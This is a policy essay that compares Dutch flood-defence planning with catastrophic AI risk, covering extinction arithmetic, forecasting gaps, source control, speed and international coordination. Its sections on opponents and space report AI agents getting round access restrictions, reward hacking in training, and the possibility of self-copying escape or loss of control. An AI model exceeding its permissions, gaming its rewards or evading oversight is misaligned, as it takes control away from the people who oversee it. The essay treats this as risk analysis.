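A dike that makes floods a tenth as likely is usually worth having even if each flood then does several times more damage, because the country can pay for the damage and rebuild. That reasoning fails for a disaster that leaves nobody to rebuild. Floods and AI also differ in what people know about the odds, how fast the hazard changes and who has the power to act. Most of these differences make AI the harder problem, but people can decide how much of the AI hazard to create, which they can't do with rainfall in the Rhine basin.

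### Recovery

After the sea flood of 1953, the Dutch closed the broken dikes, pumped out the land and moved back. The deaths were permanent, but the country could still learn from the flood. Human extinction would make both rebuilding and learning impossible. A lasting loss of control to AI systems might do the same even if people survived, because they could no longer correct their mistake.

The same safety standard therefore means something different for the two hazards. If the yearly chance of a disaster stays at 1 in 1,250, the old standard for the upper rivers, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is

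(1,249/1,250)^1,000 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45%. For a polder, this means slightly better than even odds of at least one flood in a thousand years, which a country can bear. If the disaster is extinction, humanity will more likely than not be gone by then. Over 10,000 years its chance of survival falls to about 1 in 3,000.

As Ord's figures imply, the risk has to keep falling, and it has to fall fast enough. Humanity has a chance of surviving for ever if the sum of the yearly chances of disaster over all future years stays below some limit, but no chance if that sum grows without limit.

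| Yearly chance of extinction, starting at 1 in 1,250 | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by another 1 in 1,250 each century | 0.8% | 0 |
| Stays the same | 45% | 0 |
| Falls to 1 in 1,251, then 1 in 1,252, and so on | 56% | 0 |
| Falls by 0.1% a year | 60% | 45% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 92% | 92% |

If the annual risk of extinction falls from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 1,251, then to 1 in 1,252, and so on, it falls too slowly to keep humanity from eventually dying out. If it instead falls by 1% a year, the risk added up over all future years equals only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 years at the starting level. *Survival Strategies* (2008) calls this number the "years at risk".

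The risk could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy transformed by AI and finds that faster growth increases the danger of extinction if nobody works to reduce that danger. In one version of the model, steady growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard every year, as in the top row of the table.

People who expect the danger to pass can fairly object that a thousand years is the wrong period. If the risk were 1 in 1,250 a year for 30 years and then ended, humanity would have a 97.6% chance of surviving. But that figure depends on a guess about when the danger will end, and a 2.4% chance of extinction is still a lot to accept.

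The finality of extinction also does not rule out every trade-off. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would usually accept only a small long-run risk of extinction in return for faster growth. The planner would accept a much larger risk if people still valued extra consumption highly once they were rich.

A dike standard can stay fixed for years, but a standard for disasters that end everything has to keep getting stricter. Van Dantzig's formula helps little here, because the optimal probability of failure falls towards zero as the possible damage grows, and the planner never reaches a point where more spending isn't worthwhile.

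### Records

The Delta Commission had far less than 10,000 years of coastal observations when it chose a standard of 1 in 10,000. Engineers could extend Wemelsfelder's line that far because ordinary high tides and extreme ones belong to the same series. The Rhine record at Lobith now covers 125 years.

No similar series leads from ordinary AI failures to a global catastrophe, and if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. Waiting for evidence would also take too long. People would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. At the same level of confidence, four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 53%.

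Planners then have to ask people for estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses estimates from a forecasting tournament to calculate the yearly danger from genetically engineered pandemics once the necessary technology exists. The study concerns biology, but it shows how far informed people can differ when no record exists.

| Estimate | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
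|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an engineered pandemic | 0.08% | 0.58% |
| Chance that such a pandemic causes extinction | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 7 on whether a pandemic will happen and about 20 on whether it would kill everyone, so they differ by a factor of about 140 on the chance of both.

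Suppose a government required the yearly risk of extinction to stay below 1 in 10,000. The superforecasters' estimate would put the risk at less than one-sixtieth of that limit, while the experts' estimate would put it above the limit. The standard could still express how much risk society was willing to accept, but an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a laboratory or an AI company.

The Dutch figures are also less exact than they look. The 95% range for the Rhine's 1-in-1,250 flow spans nearly 6,000 cubic metres a second. A very rough calculation, based on how probability varies with flow in the estimates of Parmet and colleagues, suggests that a dike built for the middle of that range could be ten times safer than intended or ten times less safe. This hundredfold range is close to the gap between the two groups of forecasters.

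But hydrologists can narrow their range with more measurements, and anyone can check them. Evidence about AI is much harder for outsiders to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, but it doesn't apply to floods, because publishing the Rhine's water levels doesn't make flooding more likely.

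AI has no comparable record, which is a reason to base rules on things an inspector can observe, such as what a model can do in tests and how well a company guards its weights. It is also a reason to require companies to report small incidents and near misses, which might in time form a series that researchers could extend. Until then, safety margins have to be wider than the Dutch ones, and politicians should be wary of any company that offers a precise probability.

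### Opponents

A criminal using AI can try one defence after another, learn from each attempt and come back the next day. A river can't search for weak points this way. In 1925 the Meuse pressed on every dike along its course and broke through at Overasselt, where the dike was weakest.

A hospital might have ten ways into its computer network, nine of which stop 99.9% of attacks and one of which stops 90%. An attacker who chose an entrance at random would get in about 1.1% of the time. One who knew about the weak entrance would get in 10% of the time, and would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Making the nine strong entrances perfect would reduce the random attacker's chance to 1% and leave the informed attacker's chance unchanged.

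Some AI systems may also find weak spots without any criminal directing them. OpenAI publishes a list of cases in which its AI agents took unauthorised actions. The list had 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In some of them, agents got round access restrictions to finish their tasks. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

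The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested how training could produce such behaviour. Developers often use an automatic program to score a model's attempts. If the model cheats and the program doesn't detect it, the cheating earns a reward and becomes more likely next time. Training could then teach a system to exploit gaps in its supervision without any developer intending it.

The nineteen cases show that a planner cannot assume, as van Dantzig could, that the hazard is independent of the defences. They do not show that the agents meant any harm. They are also too few to estimate a rate, and OpenAI chose which ones to describe.

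Having an opponent also has some advantages, because an opponent, unlike the Rhine, can sometimes be deterred. The police can arrest a criminal, and a developer can retrain a model or switch it off. OpenAI responded to the incidents partly by strengthening its security and extending its monitoring. Computer security specialists have faced intelligent opponents for decades and still keep most services running.

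Experience with deliberate attacks suggests spending first on the weakest defence, paying people to attack it before a criminal does, and keeping some weaknesses confidential until they are repaired. Dutch authorities can publish which dikes fall short without making a flood more likely, but a public map of a hospital's unprotected entrances would help an attacker.

### Control at the source

Flood planners take the storm as given, but AI developers create the hazard themselves. Society can therefore use *source control* for AI, which means reducing a hazard where it arises instead of defending against it or absorbing it.

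Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases much of the company's strategy on this difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

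On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. ABC News reported the announcement that day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that gives the delay as at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

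The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, then used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, which is about 6% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

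Even on this estimate, the delay gives Anthropic six weeks to secure and align one model, which is mainly what it wanted the time for. But the estimate also shows that stopping one stage of the work is weak source control if everything else continues.

Amodei's proposed "waiting period" would do more. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

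| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of figures agree well, but both depend on one model, so they are hardly independent evidence. Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". If the delay to superintelligence kept growing at the rate seen between waiting periods of 14 and 60 days, delaying it by a year would take a waiting period of about six months. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is modest because companies continue their research with the best model they already use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

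Floods also have a human source, since greenhouse gas emissions raise the sea level and probably the highest flows on the Rhine, so cutting emissions is a form of source control. But the Netherlands produces only a small share of the world's emissions, and the sea will keep rising for centuries after emissions stop. The country therefore needs its dikes whatever happens to the climate treaties.

Source control can work faster for AI than for floods, and it involves fewer people. A model that nobody trains cannot cause harm, and only a few companies can train the most advanced ones. Published weights, like carbon dioxide already in the air, are hard to take back, so source control is most useful before release.

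Source control also has a drawback that few flood defences share, because slowing AI delays its benefits in medicine and elsewhere. That is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. Over the long run, even very small risks would be too high unless they kept falling. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 90%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only 37%.

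### Speed

The Dutch dike programme runs to 2050, and its engineers have some idea of how far the sea will rise by then. AI developers have no comparable idea of how capable their models will be next year. METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

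At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, the interval between editions of the Delta Programme. In the six years between full Dutch reviews, it would double twenty times, or grow about a millionfold. A time horizon of 27 hours would become nearly 14,000 working years. This shows how poorly the Dutch review schedule suits AI, though it isn't a forecast, since trends like this rarely last so long.

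Fast growth also changes when planners have to act. For a steadily rising sea, they subtract the rise expected during construction. When a hazard doubles at regular intervals, they have to divide instead:

level for starting work = critical level / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

Suppose again that hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable computers, and that the danger becomes serious when models can carry out 160-hour hacking tasks, about a month's work. The length of task that models can manage would double five times in those 18 months, so the hospitals would have to start when models could manage five-hour tasks. At that stage the threat would still look minor, and a hospital director would have trouble defending the expense. With London's 30-year lead time, the formula gives a starting level far too low to measure.

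The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

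Time horizons also leave out much of what people do at work. AI progress is fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts should focus on when people will adopt AI rather than when it will reach a given capability. They distinguish between inventing a method and getting people to use it. Electric generators were common for almost 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up no more than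 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make doctors and regulators cautious, which gives society time to adapt.

This is a good reply for harms that come from using AI too soon. It is less convincing for attacks, because a hospital that is slow to adopt AI can still be attacked by a criminal who already uses it. Slow adoption by customers also would not have prevented some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, because they happened during the company's own testing.

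Laws usually change slowly as well. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Governments could respond by giving an agency the power to change detailed rules between acts of parliament. The pace of AI also favours protection that does not soon become obsolete, and source control that gains time.

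### Space

A river flood stays on low ground, so people can walk to a hill and neighbouring provinces can send boats. A dike failure in one place usually makes other places safer, as Eijgenraam noted about the Betuwe. Governments can also choose where the water goes, as the Americans did at Birds Point.

Software failures, by contrast, tend to happen together, because services that share an AI model also share its flaws. Suppose twenty hospitals use AI, and each has a 1 in 1,250 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty hospitals fail in the same year is practically zero. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, that chance is 1 in 1,250. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when all twenty fail together, no other hospital in the group can take the patients.

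In Jackson's comparison with fire, an AI incident can start small in one firm and spread, or it can affect a wide area almost at once. It might spread through supply chains, information systems or even the labour market. Fire brigades prepare for this by building firebreaks before a fire starts, and AI can have similar barriers. For example, operators can keep a power station's controls off the internet, and hospitals can use different models from one another.

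AI's closest equivalent to a spillway is a closed test environment, where developers let a model misbehave so that it does not do so elsewhere. The disclosed incidents show that these environments can leak, and OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. A leak involving an ordinary model may be easy to clean up. But if a system could copy itself and avoid detection, planners could not assume that any chosen area would contain it, and people would have no safe place to retreat to.

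For ordinary failures, the difference in space is therefore a reason to build compartments early and avoid depending on a single supplier. It does not support letting a dangerous system escape in a controlled way, the way engineers let a river flood a polder.

### Authority

The Dutch can tax everyone behind a dike, set a legal standard for the dike and inspect it. They developed this power over centuries, and in 1925 the district at Overasselt could still refuse to raise its dike. AI companies today are in a position similar to that district's, but they face rival firms and rival countries instead of neighboring districts.

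In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

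AI companies are under strong competitive pressure. According to Amodei's essay, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that stops all its work for six weeks loses half its lead unless its rivals stop for as long. The Dutch solve the same kind of problem with taxes, so that no landowner can gain by paying less than the neighbours.

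The lead also limits how much time one country can gain. If the United States stopped altogether and China continued at the same speed, the first dangerous system would arrive at most 6 to 12 months later. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so probably requires an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks the United States should pause research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

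Both positions are gambles. Lifland's plan depends on China responding to a pause, with a fallback of resuming slowly if it does not. Amodei's depends on companies learning to control far more capable systems in the time the present lead allows. The size of that lead supports Lifland's point that no American policy can gain many years unless China slows down too, but it does not show that China would agree to do so.

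Rivals sometimes cooperate. Rhine countries discuss how much water to hold back upstream, although the Netherlands cannot order Germany to store any. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei reports that other companies became more interested in a safety measure after job candidates said it was their reason for choosing Anthropic.

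AI has no equivalent of a water board, with the power to tax and inspect every developer, so governments have reason to work on treaties and on ways to verify them. In the meantime, governments need domestic protection that still works if another country does not cooperate.

### Which AI harms resemble floods?

Flood policy works best as a model for a harm when society can recover from it, smaller cases happen often enough to learn from, and people can limit its spread. AI harms vary widely on all three conditions.

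| Harm | Recovery | Record | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other routine misuse | Yes, though some victims lose everything | Many cases | Mostly limited to the victims |
| Cyberattack on a hospital or power grid | Yes, usually within days or months | Decades of attacks, most of them without AI | Fast, but operators can disconnect systems |
| Accidents with AI agents | Usually | A few years of reports | Depends on how many services share a model |
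| Engineered pandemic | Probably, after great loss of life | Natural pandemics only | Worldwide |
| Lasting loss of control, or extinction | No | None | No safe area |

Fraud, cyberattacks and most accidents resemble floods closely enough for planners to borrow from the Dutch. They can estimate expected annual damage, set stricter standards where more is at stake, review those standards on fixed dates and pay for recovery. The incidents Jackson describes are of this kind, although many of them together could cost a great deal. Planners would still have to allow for attackers who look for weak spots and for a hazard that can grow tenfold in a year.

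Extinction and lasting loss of control do not belong in that group. Nobody can average their losses over centuries or compensate the victims, and a society that permanently accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of them each year would eventually suffer one. Prevention and source control are the useful tools for these harms.

An engineered pandemic falls between the two. By the tournament estimates, between 96% and 99.8% of such pandemics would leave enough survivors for humanity to recover, so vaccines and hospital reserves would be well worth having. Humanity would not recover from the remaining 0.2% to 4%, which justifies stricter control over who can obtain the means to cause one.

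A single incident can also move from one group to another, depending on how quickly staff notice it. If an AI system copied itself out of a company's control and staff noticed within an hour, they might treat it as an ordinary security breach and shut it down. But OpenAI took months to find some of its much milder incidents.
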